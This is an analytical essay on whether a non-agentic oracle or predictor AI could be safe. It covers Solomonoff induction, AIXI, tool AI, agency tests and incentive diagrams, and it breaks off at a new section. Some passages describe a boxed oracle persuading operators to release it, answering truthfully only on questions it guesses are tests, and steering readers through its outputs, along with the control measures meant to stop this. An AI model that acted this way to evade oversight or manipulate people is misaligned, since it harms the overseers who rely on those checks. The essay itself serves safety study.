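# Non-agentic oracle AI: could a predictor that takes no actions be safe and useful?

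## A learner that models the world and takes no actions

A non-agentic oracle AI is a proposed AI that learns a general model of the world and lets people examine what it has learned, but has no goals, makes no decisions and takes no actions. Much of the worry in the long debate about how to build very capable AI safely concerns machines that pursue goals, because a machine far better than people at reaching its goals would reach them whether or not its makers had chosen good ones. Supporters of the non-agentic design want an AI that has such a machine's knowledge but doesn't pursue goals. Critics doubt this is possible, at least for an AI general enough to be worth building.

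Writers on this subject use a few terms loosely. A *predictor* is a system that assigns probabilities to statements or observations, given data, such as a weather model that gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. An *agent* is a system that selects its outputs for their expected effects. A chess program is an agent within the game, since it chooses each move for what the move should lead to. An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. It may or may not have goals of its own, and much of the disagreement about oracles comes from people having different kinds of system in mind.

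### The proposal and the argument it started

A short version of the proposal appears in the comments on *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*, a 2014 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The post is a personal essay on whether to live by fixed aims or by traits such as courage and loyalty, but its commenters also argued about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then looking for a mathematical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose goals would be good for humanity. One worry was that the search might take five years or five hundred. One suggestion was to first build an oracle, a machine that only processes data, cannot act on the world, and is closely watched.

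Another commenter thought even the watching was unnecessary, arguing that a machine without an algorithm that outputs decisions is "just a learner" and cannot possibly damage human interests. The commenter called the plan only "semi" reasonable, because someone would still have to understand the debug output and use it productively. *Debug output* here means a display of the learner's internal state for its operators, like the variable values a programmer reads after pausing a program. The program did not compose that display or choose it as an action.

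Later, the commenters discussed using an oracle to solve the Friendly AI problem itself, and one objected that building a trustworthy oracle was already a large part of that problem. In reply, a commenter described the design as "a very general learning algorithm with some debug output", with no decision theory or utility function built in. (A utility function scores outcomes by how desirable they are, and a decision theory is a rule for making choices based on those scores and beliefs about the world.) The commenter added that the design would be safe "since it has no capability or desire to do anything."

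That sentence gives two independent reasons, that the machine has no means of acting and that it has no goals. Either could be true without the other. The first is weaker than it looks, because a machine can still affect the world, however narrowly, through a display that people read and act on. The argument therefore depends mostly on the absence of goals.

A learner's *hypothesis class* is the set of possible explanations of the data that it can consider. A program that fits only straight lines to points has a small hypothesis class, and it can't produce a curve however much data it has. A hypothesis class is *Turing-complete* if it can express any computation a computer with unlimited time and memory could perform. Ordinary programming languages have this property, so a learner that can consider any program as a hypothesis has about as large a class as anyone knows how to define.

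The argument then went through these moves, in this order:

1. The learner is safe, because it has neither the ability nor the wish to do anything.
2. A critic answers that an oracle needs goals to be of any use, and a defender asks why, calling the claim philosophical speculation.
3. Another reply holds that such a system would probably not think about what people want it to think about, and the defender concedes the point, adding that a human could perhaps focus the system by hand.
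4. A critic claims that every practical learning algorithm, down to the support vector machine (a standard method for sorting data into classes), already has a utility function and something like a decision theory.
5. The defender answers that a null output does exist, and that a machine with only inputs and a debug view cannot "narrow the future", that is, make some outcomes in the world more likely and others less.
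6. The critic asks what use a learner could be if it cannot model itself or its surroundings, and adds that physics is Turing-complete, so that only Turing-complete hypotheses could capture the outside world.
7. The defender replies that the learner would indeed have Turing-complete models of its environment, and would lack only the power to decide or act.
8. The critic concludes that such a learner, with enough data, could model itself, its debug view and its operators' reactions, so that its internal steps would "to its own knowledge" shift the odds of events outside it.

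The short exchange ends there, with the last objection unanswered and nothing proved. But together the critic's questions form a dilemma. If the hypothesis class is small, the learner is harmless and does little that existing software could not do. If the class is large enough to cover the physical world, it also covers the learner, the screen and the person reading the screen. A defender has to show either that a small class can be useful or that a large one can be safe. The defender in the thread took the second course, and the most precise statement in its favor is that the machine would be "a Solomonoff Inducer approximation, not an AIXI approximation."

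### Prediction with no action in it

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are mathematical idealisations. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) introduces them as proposed answers to how to solve machine learning and artificial intelligence given infinite computation. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s, is the proposed answer for learning.

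*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* describes the method in plain words. Take some data and consider every program that outputs exactly that data so far. Each program also implies something about what comes next. Combine their predictions, with a weight for each program that falls exponentially as the program gets longer. One proviso prevents double counting: a program that merely continues another program on the list does not count again. In symbols, write x for the data so far and ℓ(p) for the length of program p in bits. Then

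M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the sum runs over all such programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next bit is b, given x, is

M(xb) / M(x).

The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of writing program p by tossing a fair coin for each of its bits. M(x) is therefore the chance that a general-purpose computer, given coin tosses as its program, prints something that starts with x. Short programs get most of the weight, which favors simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones.

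As a toy example, suppose only three programs exist. The first is 3 bits long and prints 0 forever. The second is 5 bits long and alternates 0 and 1 forever. The third is 6 bits long and prints 0101, then only 1s. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64. Dividing each weight by their sum gives starting probabilities of 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11, so the learner initially puts most of its probability on the string of zeros.

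The learner then observes the bits 0, 1, 0, 1. All three programs predicted the first 0, so their probabilities don't change. The first program got the next bit wrong, so it is ruled out permanently. The other two predicted all four bits correctly, so they keep their original ratio of two to one. The alternating program now has probability 2/3 and predicts that the next bit is 0, while the other has probability 1/3 and predicts 1. The learner reports a probability of 2/3 for 0 and does nothing else.

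When the sum includes all programs instead of three, the method has a strong guarantee. Suppose that some program of length ℓ is producing the data. That program alone contributes 2^(−ℓ) to M(x), however long x grows, so M(x) can never fall below that figure. The learner's surprise at each bit is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it had assigned to what then happened. Multiplying probabilities means adding surprises, so the total surprise over an endless sequence is at most ℓ bits. In the toy case, if the 6-bit program is the true one, the learner's total surprise is about three and a half bits, nearly half of it when the alternation breaks. After that it makes no more mistakes. The guarantee covers any deterministic source that a computer could simulate, and a similar one holds for computable sources with chance in them, which is why the method is appealing as a model of fully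 general learning.

Neither formula ranks one future above another, so the learner would give the same 2/3 whether the next bit stood for rain or for a global catastrophe. Neither has a term for what the reader does with the number or for how accurate the learner will be next year. If the machine in the LessWrong thread were a Solomonoff inducer, the claim that it has no desires would be literally true.

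However, the thread offers only an *approximation* of the ideal learner. No computer can carry out the full sum, because it ranges over infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print its next bit. A real machine has to leave most programs out and cut others short, so some part of it must determine which ones to run and for how long. The defender concedes that utility functions are useful for specifying where to reduce "logical uncertainty", which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already has, such as the output of a program one has not finished running. The ideal learner has no logical uncertainty, so it never has to choose what to work on, but an approximation does. Comparing the approximation with the ideal cannot settle whether this internal allocation of computation amounts to deciding anything in a sense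 that matters for safety.

### What AIXI adds

In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's method with decision theory to define AIXI, an idealised agent. As in Solomonoff's method, its hypotheses are programs that could have produced the data, but each program also takes the agent's actions as input. After each action, the agent receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward.

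Write h for the history of actions and percepts so far, a for an action, e for a percept and r(e) for the reward in it. The weighted programs supply P(e | h, a), the probability of percept e if the agent takes action a after history h. AIXI assigns each history a value,

V(h) = max over a of Σ P(e | h, a) × (r(e) + V(hae)), where the sum runs over all percepts e,

with V set to zero at the end of the agent's planning horizon. It then takes the action that reaches the maximum. Unrolled, the formula alternates between averaging over what the world might do and maximising over what the agent might do, all the way to the horizon.

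P is Solomonoff-style prediction. The rest of the formula consists of the rewards, which define what counts as good, and the "max", which picks actions accordingly. Removing these two parts leaves a predictor. In the thread's comparison, the proposed learner would compute something like P without maximising over actions.

Adding a button to the toy case shows how an agent differs from a predictor. The two surviving programs keep their probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Under both, pressing the button makes the next bit a 1, and leaving it alone lets the sequence continue as before. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if the next bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is 1/3 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses, so it presses. The agent has narrowed the future, because a bit that had a one-in-three chance of being a 1 is now certain to be one. A predictor with the same two programs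 would give an operator the same two numbers, a 1/3 chance of a 1 without the press and certainty with it, but the button would stay unpressed unless somebody pressed it.

So the distinction between a learner and an agent is real and exact, at least for ideal versions of each. But anyone with a good predictor of what actions lead to can turn it into an agent with very little extra work, by adding a step that picks the action whose predicted outcome best meets a chosen goal. The learner's lack of goals protects people from the machine but not from its owners. The thread's main defender of the harmless learner seems to have seen this, and in the end preferred a proper Friendly AI to the use of "an Oracle Learner by untrustworthy humans." Yoshua Bengio and colleagues drew the same line between prediction and action in a much later design, Scientist AI.

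### Oracles that have goals

Most of the older literature on oracles is about a different kind of machine. *Oracle AI*, an entry in LessWrong's encyclopaedia, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and defines an oracle as a superintelligent system that only answers questions and cannot act in the world. The definition leaves open what motives the machine has, if any, but writers in this tradition generally assume it has some.

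The standard treatment is *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. Its oracle is a confined AI with no physical manipulators that communicates with people only through text. The chief danger is that it persuades someone to release it. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, covers the same ground and cites as evidence five games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, played a boxed AI. Each opponent stood to get $10 for not releasing him, and he persuaded three of the five to let him out. Five games with a human player and trivial stakes are weak evidence about superintelligent machines, but they make it hard to believe that a text channel is safe merely because it carries only text.

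The remedies in the companion paper treat the oracle as a captive. The operators can seal the hardware in a bunker, wipe the oracle's memory after each run, and restrict its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". They can put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie would succeed only if they all told the same one. They can also check a random sample of answers, chosen after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could guess which questions were tests might behave well only on those. A commenter in the thread under *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics* proposed a more elaborate check. The operators would compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the oracle's result and use it to choose which slices of the computation log to inspect, so that faking a clean log would take far more computing than producing the honest result did.

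These precautions all make sense against a system that might try to get around them. According to the companion paper, the largest gains should come from work on the oracle's motives, which means finding motives that would lead it to stay in the box, answer truthfully and not plot. The learner in the thread has no motives, which removes several of the dangers, because it has no reason to flatter its keeper or hide a trap in a blueprint. Other dangers the paper mentions remain, because they don't depend on the machine having motives: owners who use an oracle selfishly or destructively, answers that are dangerous in themselves, and a society so dependent on the machine that nobody dares turn it off.

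Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to give an oracle safe goals. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that it is much easier than giving them to an AI that acts freely, because libertarians, communists and Kantians would build very different "safe" autonomous machines but could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. A taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, summarised on LessWrong, reaches the opposite conclusion. It holds that an intelligent agent could have a deep effect on the world even through a question-and-answer channel, so it is safe only if its goals fully match human ones, and anyone who could achieve that could build a Friendly AI directly. The companion paper's discussion of rules gives some support to this second view. To tell the oracle to stay in its box, designers would have to define "the oracle" to cover every copy of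 its code, every slightly altered copy, and every set of programs that together behave as it would. If the goalless design works, its builders avoid this problem because they have no goal to specify.

Yudkowsky argues in *Dreams of Friendliness*, as LessWrong summarises it, that even an oracle must optimise for a goal. An oracle could believe a vast number of things, very few of them correct, so some process must select the correct ones. He reasons that this process is an optimisation whose goal is correct beliefs. More computing power would serve that goal, so an oracle might conclude that it would answer best if it turned all the matter around it into computers.

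The first half of this argument is hard to deny, because Solomonoff induction does select among programs. The toy learner discarded one and kept two. The second half needs a further step. To seize matter for computing, a system has to represent getting more computing power as something it could do, predict what would follow, and favour doing it for that reason. The formula for M includes none of these steps. It rules out programs that don't match the data, and the learner never compares ways of becoming more accurate. The argument uses the word "goal" for two different things, selecting beliefs by their fit with the past and selecting actions by their effect on the future. A real approximation has to allocate limited computing time, which may blur this difference, but somebody would have to show that for the particular approximation.

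In Muehlhauser's taxonomy, the learner in the thread would be a predictor, which takes a body of data and produces a probability distribution over possible future data. The taxonomy lists predictors under "oracular non-AIs", separately from oracles that are true agents. It records two suggested dangers: predictors might seek goals that do not match humanity's, and their predictions might influence people.

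### Tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a different design, which he called "tool AI". Google Maps computes a good route and shows it, and the driver decides whether to take it. A general tool AI would likewise work out which action scores best on some measure, then display that action with its likely results and some alternatives, and leave the user to act.

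People often confuse a tool AI with the goalless learner, but the formulas help distinguish them. A tool AI keeps the "max" and prints the answer instead of carrying it out, as AIXI would. The learner in the thread has no "max", so it would model the roads and how the traffic will probably move, but somebody else would have to look for a route.

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, the same year, focused on the tool's display. A plan in a complex world has far more consequences than anyone can read, so the tool must choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it needs a model of what the user cares about and of how the user will take the report. A tool that did this properly would be pursuing a goal, which is to make the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences accurate, and it would pursue that goal by influencing what a person thinks.

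The objection is strong against a machine that writes reports, and weaker against one that only lets people inspect its internal state. But someone still has to do the sorting that Yudkowsky describes, and with only a debug view, that would be the operators. They would be looking at a model of a large part of the world, in whatever format the learning algorithm produced.

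## The argument that it cannot narrow the future

The main defender of the goalless learner in the LessWrong thread thought its safety followed from what it is. A machine with only inputs and a debug view would "by definition" be unable to narrow the future of anything, "even its own internal states." Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The learner has no decision procedure.
2. It has no outputs except a debug view.
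3. A system with no decision procedure, and no outputs except a debug view, cannot narrow the future.
4. A system that cannot narrow the future is safe.

The remark about internal states is wrong, because learning consists of narrowing one's internal states, as the toy learner did when it ruled out the string of zeros. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that remark. The critics in the thread attacked the first two premises, but much of the problem is in the last two. Both use the phrase "narrow the future", and each needs a different reading of it to be plausible.

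### Does every learner already make decisions?

The first premise runs into the critic's claim that even a support vector machine has a utility function and something like a decision theory.

Suppose a bank describes each transaction by a single number and has three labelled examples. The transactions at 0 and 1 were honest and the one at 5 was fraud. Any cut-off between 1 and 5 separates the two classes. A support vector machine puts it at 3, as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. The distance from the cut-off to the nearest example is the *margin*, here 2, and training the machine means finding the cut-off with the largest margin.

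To find it, the standard method gives each example a label y, which is +1 for fraud and −1 for honest, and a weight α that cannot be negative. It then looks for the weights that maximise

Σ αᵢ − ½ Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, subject to Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0,

where x is the number describing the transaction. The examples that still have a positive weight at the end fix the position of the cut-off. Because of the side condition, the program can't change one weight alone. In *sequential minimal optimisation*, a method that John Platt published in 1998, it picks two weights, solves for their best values while holding the others still, and repeats. Rules of thumb govern the choice of pair. The program usually starts from an example that the current cut-off handles badly and looks for a partner that allows a large change.

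In the bank's case all three weights start at zero. Suppose the program first pairs the examples at 0 and 5. It raises both weights to 0.08, which raises the score from 0 to 0.08 and puts the cut-off at 2.5. The honest transaction at 1 is then too close to the cut-off, so the program picks it next and moves the weight from the example at 0 to the example at 1. The score rises to about 0.109. Finally, the program pairs the examples at 1 and 5 and raises both weights to 0.125. The score is then 0.125, the cut-off is at 3, and no further change would raise the score.

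The critic is right that this procedure has a score and takes steps to raise it. The defender answered that finding the extremum of a cost function differs from planning a sequence of actions. The critic replied that the most popular training method for these machines does plan a sequence, "complete with heuristics as to which action to take." Its actions only change a data structure in the computer's memory, but so do a chess program's moves, and people readily say that a chess program makes decisions.

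"Plan" is too strong a word for what the program in the bank's computer did. At each step it searched for an immediate improvement, without looking ahead to later steps. A chess program does look ahead, but that can't be the difference that matters for safety, since a robot that always takes the step bringing it nearest to its target could do a lot of damage without planning. The steps being internal doesn't help the defender's argument either, for the reason the critic gave.

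A better place to look is the score, and what could change it. The support vector machine's score depends on the weights and on three stored examples. Nothing that happens at the bank after training can raise it or lower it. A chess program's score depends on the position on the board, and the opponent enters its calculations only as a source of legal moves, so distracting the opponent would not count as an improvement. Both programs optimise inside a closed domain. The critic agreed that such programs are harmless, but put it down to the simplicity of the plans they can consider, which are not Turing-complete. That explanation seems incomplete. A designer could give a learner the richest hypothesis class there is, and if the score still measured only the fit to stored data, affecting the world would still not improve it. (A hypothesis might itself contain something that plans, which is a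 separate danger.)

So the first premise is false if "decision procedure" covers every step that a program takes to improve a score. A weaker version is that the learner has no procedure that selects among options by their predicted effects on the outside world. This is true of the support vector machine and of Solomonoff induction. Whether it is true of an approximation to Solomonoff induction depends on how the approximation allocates its computing time. The domain stays closed if it favours computations that improve the fit to data it already has, but if it favours whatever will make it more accurate next year, its objective depends on what happens next year.

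### Tests for agency

One can see what the score depends on in a small program by reading its code. Nobody can do that with a large learned network, so a test that doesn't require inspecting the network's internals would help.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose one based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things mechanically and others by beliefs and desires. They call a system a *device* when they describe it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by the function it optimises. The two descriptions compete as explanations of the same behaviour. Write M_d for the probability that the device explanations, averaged together, give to what the system did, and M_g for the corresponding figure for the agent explanations. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

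P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They test this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, making mistakes at some rate. If it is a device, it follows a table of reflexes that gives a move for each combination of its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With 24 combinations and four possible moves, there are about 280 trillion such tables.

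Two cases worked out from the test's formulas show how it behaves. Suppose the triangle, already facing up, takes ten steps up an empty column towards the red balloon. The agent explanation gives this a probability of at least 1/44, which is 1/4 for the choice of balloon times 1/11 for a perfect record when the mistake rate is unknown. The device explanation gives it 1/286, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is at least 87%. Now suppose the triangle makes five laps along the walls of a room five cells square, with the balloons away from its path. On a closed loop, half the moves lead towards any given balloon and half lead away from it, so the agent explanation fits poorly. A reflex table that turns left at walls fits all 80 moves, and the device explanation is favoured by more than a million to one.

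The first verdict is doubtful, because "keep going up" is about the simplest reflex there is, and ten steps of it hardly show a desire for balloons. The test favours the agent explanation because it divides its prior probability among a vast number of reflex tables but only four goals. A prior that favours short rules could well reverse the result. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition relative, because the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how easily the observer can apply each kind of explanation.

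Two of their informal examples, taken from Dennett, matter more for the oracle than the triangle does. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The other example is a game-playing computer, in this case the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can play at a high level without searching through future moves. Described mechanically, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short description that works. So a system can count as an agent by this test even if no part of it weighs consequences. Someone who defends the first premise by pointing out that the code contains no decision theory hasn't shown that the system will behave like a device.

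A good predictor looks more like the thermostat. One could say that it reports the probabilities that follow from its data, or that it reports whatever will turn out most accurate. Both descriptions are short, and in nearly every case they imply the same forecast. They differ only where the report can influence the event it is about, as with self-fulfilling predictions. An observer would therefore learn almost nothing from a thousand ordinary forecasts about which description is better. The observer would have to find the rare cases in which a slanted report would come true and an honest one would not, and see which one the predictor gives.

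Zachary Kenton and colleagues take a different approach in *Discovering Agents* (2022). *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds its own definition of agency on theirs, states theirs informally: agents are systems that would adapt their policy if they knew that their decisions affected the world differently. (A policy is the rule that determines a system's output from its situation.) The definition concerns how a system functions, not whether it is conscious. It compares the system's behavior in two worlds rather than comparing two descriptions of the system. An example that Yudkowsky used for another purpose fits the definition well. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any single turn, but can predict that they will end up at the airport. If the police had closed a road, the friend would have taken different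 turns, because the friend picks each turn for where it leads.

Applying this to a predictor means changing how the world responds to the forecast, not what is being forecast. Suppose a program displays a 70% chance that a hurricane will hit a certain town. In one world the town evacuates whenever the screen shows 70% or more, and in the other nobody reads the screen. The storm is the same in both. If the program would display 70% in both worlds, even when its data include a full account of how the town reacts, it does not choose its display for its effect on the town. In the toy case with a button, if an engineer rewired the button so that pressing it produced a 0, a good predictor would give a new answer about what pressing it leads to, because the subject of the forecast has changed. Counting that as adaptation would classify every accurate predictor as an agent.

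The comparison leaves open what counts as part of the system. A finished weather program may apply the same rule whatever its viewers do. But if a television company retrained the program every month and kept whichever version drew the largest audience, different reactions from viewers would produce a different rule. In that case, the program and its retraining together qualify as an agent, although the program alone does not. So nobody can settle the first premise for a learned predictor by examining only the finished machine.

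### Is there such a thing as no output?

The critic took the argument against the second premise from Yudkowsky, who had written that a string of zeros sent to a motorised arm is as much an output as any other string, and that "there is no privileged null." The defender replied that null outputs do exist, and that the learner would have no outputs in any case.

Yudkowsky is right about machines that have an output channel. Whether a crane holds or drops its load when it receives zeros depends on how someone wired it. The same applies to screens. If a fire alarm panel stays dark, the night watchman concludes that there is no fire and carries on as before, so the dark panel affects what he does just as a red light would.

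Strictly speaking, every machine has some channel through which it affects the world. In 2008 Yudkowsky discussed a proposal to give an AI the goal of having no effects on the world except through its answers. He pointed out that the parts of a spinning hard drive pull on things outside the computer and can shift them by about the diameter of a neutron, and that in a chaotic system a disturbance that small can grow into a large one. A goal that forbids every other effect is therefore impossible to meet. A programmers' legend gives a more visible example, in which a disk drive shook its way across a machine room and jammed the only door.

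This is a good objection to the goal that Yudkowsky was discussing. As an objection to the learner, it proves too much, because it would apply equally to a brick, which also pulls on its surroundings. His remark about the null output concerns a system that chooses among outputs, for which doing nothing is one more option with its own consequences. He made the same point about people in another 2008 essay, arguing that someone who receives unlimited power and decides not to use it has also made a choice, though he allowed that calling this taking over the world would stretch the ordinary meaning of the words. The remark about the null output doesn't apply to the learner if the learner doesn't choose its outputs.

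The second premise fails for a much more ordinary reason. People act on what a debug view shows them, and they would have no other reason to build the learner. All of the learner's usefulness and most of its influence on the world come through the exception in "no outputs except a debug view".

The defender could reply that a debug view differs from a written answer because the operators decide what to look at. A program that always shows the contents of one place in memory can't choose how to word a message. But the learner still produced those contents. If some part of the learner were adjusting its internal states for their effect on readers, the debug view would show the result unchanged, so any protection has to come from how the learner computes the numbers on display.

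### Narrowing in bits

"Narrowing the future" is still a loose phrase. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gives a way of putting a number on something close to it. It takes a measure over the possible outcomes, which can be a simple count, and a preference ordering that ranks them. Take the outcome that actually happened, and find the share p of all outcomes that rank at least as high. The optimisation power in bits is

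log₂ (1/p).

Hitting an outcome in the top 1/1,024 takes 10 bits, and one in the top millionth takes about 20. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions were equally likely, forcing it into the right one takes only one bit, so the number of bits doesn't measure how much is at stake. In the toy case with the button, the agent turned a one-in-three chance of a 1 into a certainty, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

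The answer depends heavily on the baseline. The original definition compares the outcome with a random draw from the possibilities. A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, a later repost of the essay for discussion, instead compares it with what would have happened without the process. Suppose a caretaker was 99% certain to set the switch correctly anyway. A machine that sets it first still exerts one bit when compared with a random draw, but only about 0.014 bits when compared with the world without the machine. For an oracle, the comparison with its absence seems more useful, because people want to know how different the world would be if nobody had switched it on.

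The answer also depends on how outcomes are ranked. Suppose a hurricane forecast empties a coastal city and almost nobody dies. If the chance of so few deaths without the forecast was 1/16, the forecast accounts for 4 bits on a ranking by lives saved. If outcomes are ranked by hotel income, the same outcome might be near the bottom, with 95% of outcomes at least as good, and the forecast would account for 0.07 bits. The forecasting program has neither ranking, so an observer has to supply one, and an observer who can choose it after the event can find optimisation in any outcome. For example, any particular string of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, and it would score 30 bits on a ranking that put that string first.

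Yudkowsky saw this problem. He answered that describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens, or else there is no point in supposing a mind. Orseau and colleagues turned essentially the same idea into a formula ten years later. A commenter under the essay pointed out that if any optimiser in the area is known to exert at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though luck alone would produce something that good only once in 1,024 tries. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the outcome is with an optimiser compared with how likely it is without one. Another commenter objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts, so a brilliant first try scores the same as a billion blind ones.

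Despite these problems, the measure helps to clarify two points in the argument about oracles. The first is Yudkowsky's claim that an oracle must optimise because it has to select correct beliefs. A learner that picks the right program from a trillion candidates does exert about 40 bits of optimisation, but those bits measure how small a target it hit among the possible states of its own memory. They don't convert into bits over the state of the world. A program that solves crosswords also reaches very improbable states of memory while leaving the world outside much as it was.

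The measure also shows that the third premise is false as it stands, because many things without a decision procedure narrow the future. Rain that falls on any of a thousand spots in a mountain valley may end up in the same lake. On a ranking that puts the lake first, gravity has narrowed the outcome by about 10 bits without deciding anything, and a number on a screen can narrow the future in the same way.

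### Three things that "narrowing" can mean

The statement that a display narrows the future can mean at least three things: that the display affects what happens, that the system's model represents that effect, or that the system selected the display because of that effect.

A thermometer under a child's tongue shows 40 degrees, and because of that reading the child is in hospital an hour later. The mercury rose because it was warm, and the thermometer contains no model of parents or hospitals.

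A hurricane forecast that empties a city has a much larger effect. Whether the program represents that effect depends on what it models. An ordinary weather model includes air and water but no people, because an evacuation doesn't affect the storm. A program that predicted the number of deaths would have to include the evacuation, and therefore the influence of its own forecast. Even then, it might simply report the number it calculated. If the head of the forecasting office adds 10 points to the probability so that people will leave, the head of the office, not the program, has chosen the number for its effect.

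A persuasive adviser, human or machine, does all three. It says what it expects will persuade the listener, and if it learned that the listener distrusts statistics, it would tell a story instead. That makes it an agent by the test in *Discovering Agents*.

| | Affects the world | Represents that effect | Selects the display for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | yes | no | no |
| Hurricane forecast | yes | only if it models the public's response | no, unless somebody slants it |
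| Persuasive adviser | yes | yes | yes |

The defender in the thread had defined "world optimization" as a system taking actions that, "to its own knowledge", skew the probabilities of future states outside itself. This definition depends on what the system represents, so the learner in the critic's last objection, which modelled its operators' reactions, would meet it. If a useful predictor must model its readers, which is a question for later, then it too would engage in world optimization by this definition, and the defender's argument would fail.

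However, the critic showed at most that a general learner could affect the world through its predictions and know that it would. That is different from making a prediction for the sake of its effect. A seismologist may know that her estimate of earthquake risk will lower house prices across a valley and publish it anyway, because it is her best estimate. She would have published the same figure if she had expected prices to rise, so nobody would say she was steering the property market, even though she knowingly affected it. For the learner to steer, somebody has to add a mechanism that uses the predicted effect to decide what it displays.

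### When a system has a reason to influence something

Tom Everitt and colleagues give this mechanism a precise form in *Agent Incentives* (2021). They draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the decision D, another is the utility U that the decision-maker tries to maximise, and the rest are ordinary facts about the world. They say there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a fact X if the decision-maker benefits, or would suffer, from the way its decision influences X. More exactly, keep the best decision in place but set X to the value it would have had under some other decision d. Write U with the subscript X_d for the resulting utility. There is an incentive on X if, for some d and for every optimal way of deciding,

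E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

Suppose an adviser earns 1 if a customer buys and 0 if not. Pitch A persuades 60% of customers and pitch B persuades 20%, so the best decision is A. If the adviser gave pitch A but the customer had the beliefs that pitch B would have produced, the adviser's expected earnings would drop from 0.6 to 0.2, so the adviser has an incentive to control what the customer believes. A hurricane forecaster who is paid for accuracy about where the storm lands has no incentive to control what the public believes. If the public's beliefs changed while the forecast stayed the same, the expected payment would not change, because those beliefs don't move the storm.

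For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive on X is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on from X to the utility, so designers can check for it on paper. If the same forecaster is rewarded for accurately predicting the number of deaths instead of the storm, a chain leads from the forecast to the public's beliefs, then to the evacuation, the deaths and finally the reward. This change alone gives an honest forecaster a possible reason to influence the public.

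A designer can sometimes remove a system's incentive to influence people by changing how its reward is calculated. One of their examples is a system that picks posts to show to users and is rewarded for clicks. The posts change people's opinions, which affect what they click, so the system has an incentive to change opinions. If the reward is instead based on the clicks predicted by a fixed model of people's earlier opinions, the incentive disappears. The posts may still change people's opinions, but the system no longer gains from it.

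The method is limited because the diagram only shows what would be worth influencing for a system that maximises the U someone has specified. A designer can write "accuracy on past data" in the utility node, but a trained network may have learned some other rule that did well in training. The diagram can show that a specification gives no reason to manipulate readers, but whether a particular machine meets that specification depends on how its builders train it.

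### The safety claim that survives

Once the three meanings are separated, the last two premises need different meanings of "narrowing" to be plausible. If narrowing means having an effect, the fourth premise is fairly secure, since a machine with no effect on anything can hardly do harm, but the third is false of any debug view that somebody reads. If narrowing means selecting outputs for their effects, the third premise becomes plausible, at least for a learner that satisfies the amended version of the first. But the fourth is then too strong, because a thermometer doesn't select its readings for their effects, and a faulty one can still do harm by leading a parent to send a sick child back to bed instead of calling a doctor.

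A more modest version of the argument is defensible. If nothing in a learner selects its states or its display for their effects on the world, the learner will not steer the world towards goals of its own. This matters because unselected effects do not adapt when people try to prevent them. If a hospital finds that a thermometer reads two degrees low, it can throw the thermometer away or add two degrees, and the thermometer will not then keep children at home by some other means. A capable agent, by contrast, plans around each precaution as it would plan around a closed road on the way to the airport. People can correct for a display that merely happens to have bad effects, provided they notice in time.

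In a later discussion of oracles, a LessWrong commenter made much the same point against the view that an oracle becomes as much an agent as any other system once people act on its answers. The commenter argued that an agent is trying to bring about a certain result, so its outputs have to vary with how it expects people to react. An oracle's answers depend on a standard such as truth, which doesn't change with the reaction, so different reactions lead to different results. The commenter set aside self-fulfilling predictions, where the truth does depend on the reaction.

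Another participant asked about the most obvious use of the answers, in which people ask the oracle what code to put into a robot and then put that code in. Suppose they ask which of about a million candidate programs would make the robot most productive. The oracle reports the true answer, and would report it whatever anybody planned to do with it. Yet that program is the best of a million at producing a certain effect in the world, which amounts to about 20 bits of optimisation for productivity. The person asking chose the ranking. If "productive" leaves out something that people care about, such as the robot not running over the cat, even a perfectly truthful oracle with no goals will name the program that ranks highest by that incomplete measure.

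## Whether a useful predictor needs Turing-complete hypotheses

An oracle that picks the most productive of a million robot programs has to work out what each program would do, and a learner that only fits straight lines can't do that. The critic in the LessWrong thread thought a safe learner would be useless for roughly this reason, arguing that physics is Turing-complete and that weaker hypotheses could not capture it. Much of this half of the critic's dilemma can be checked.

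### What weaker classes can express

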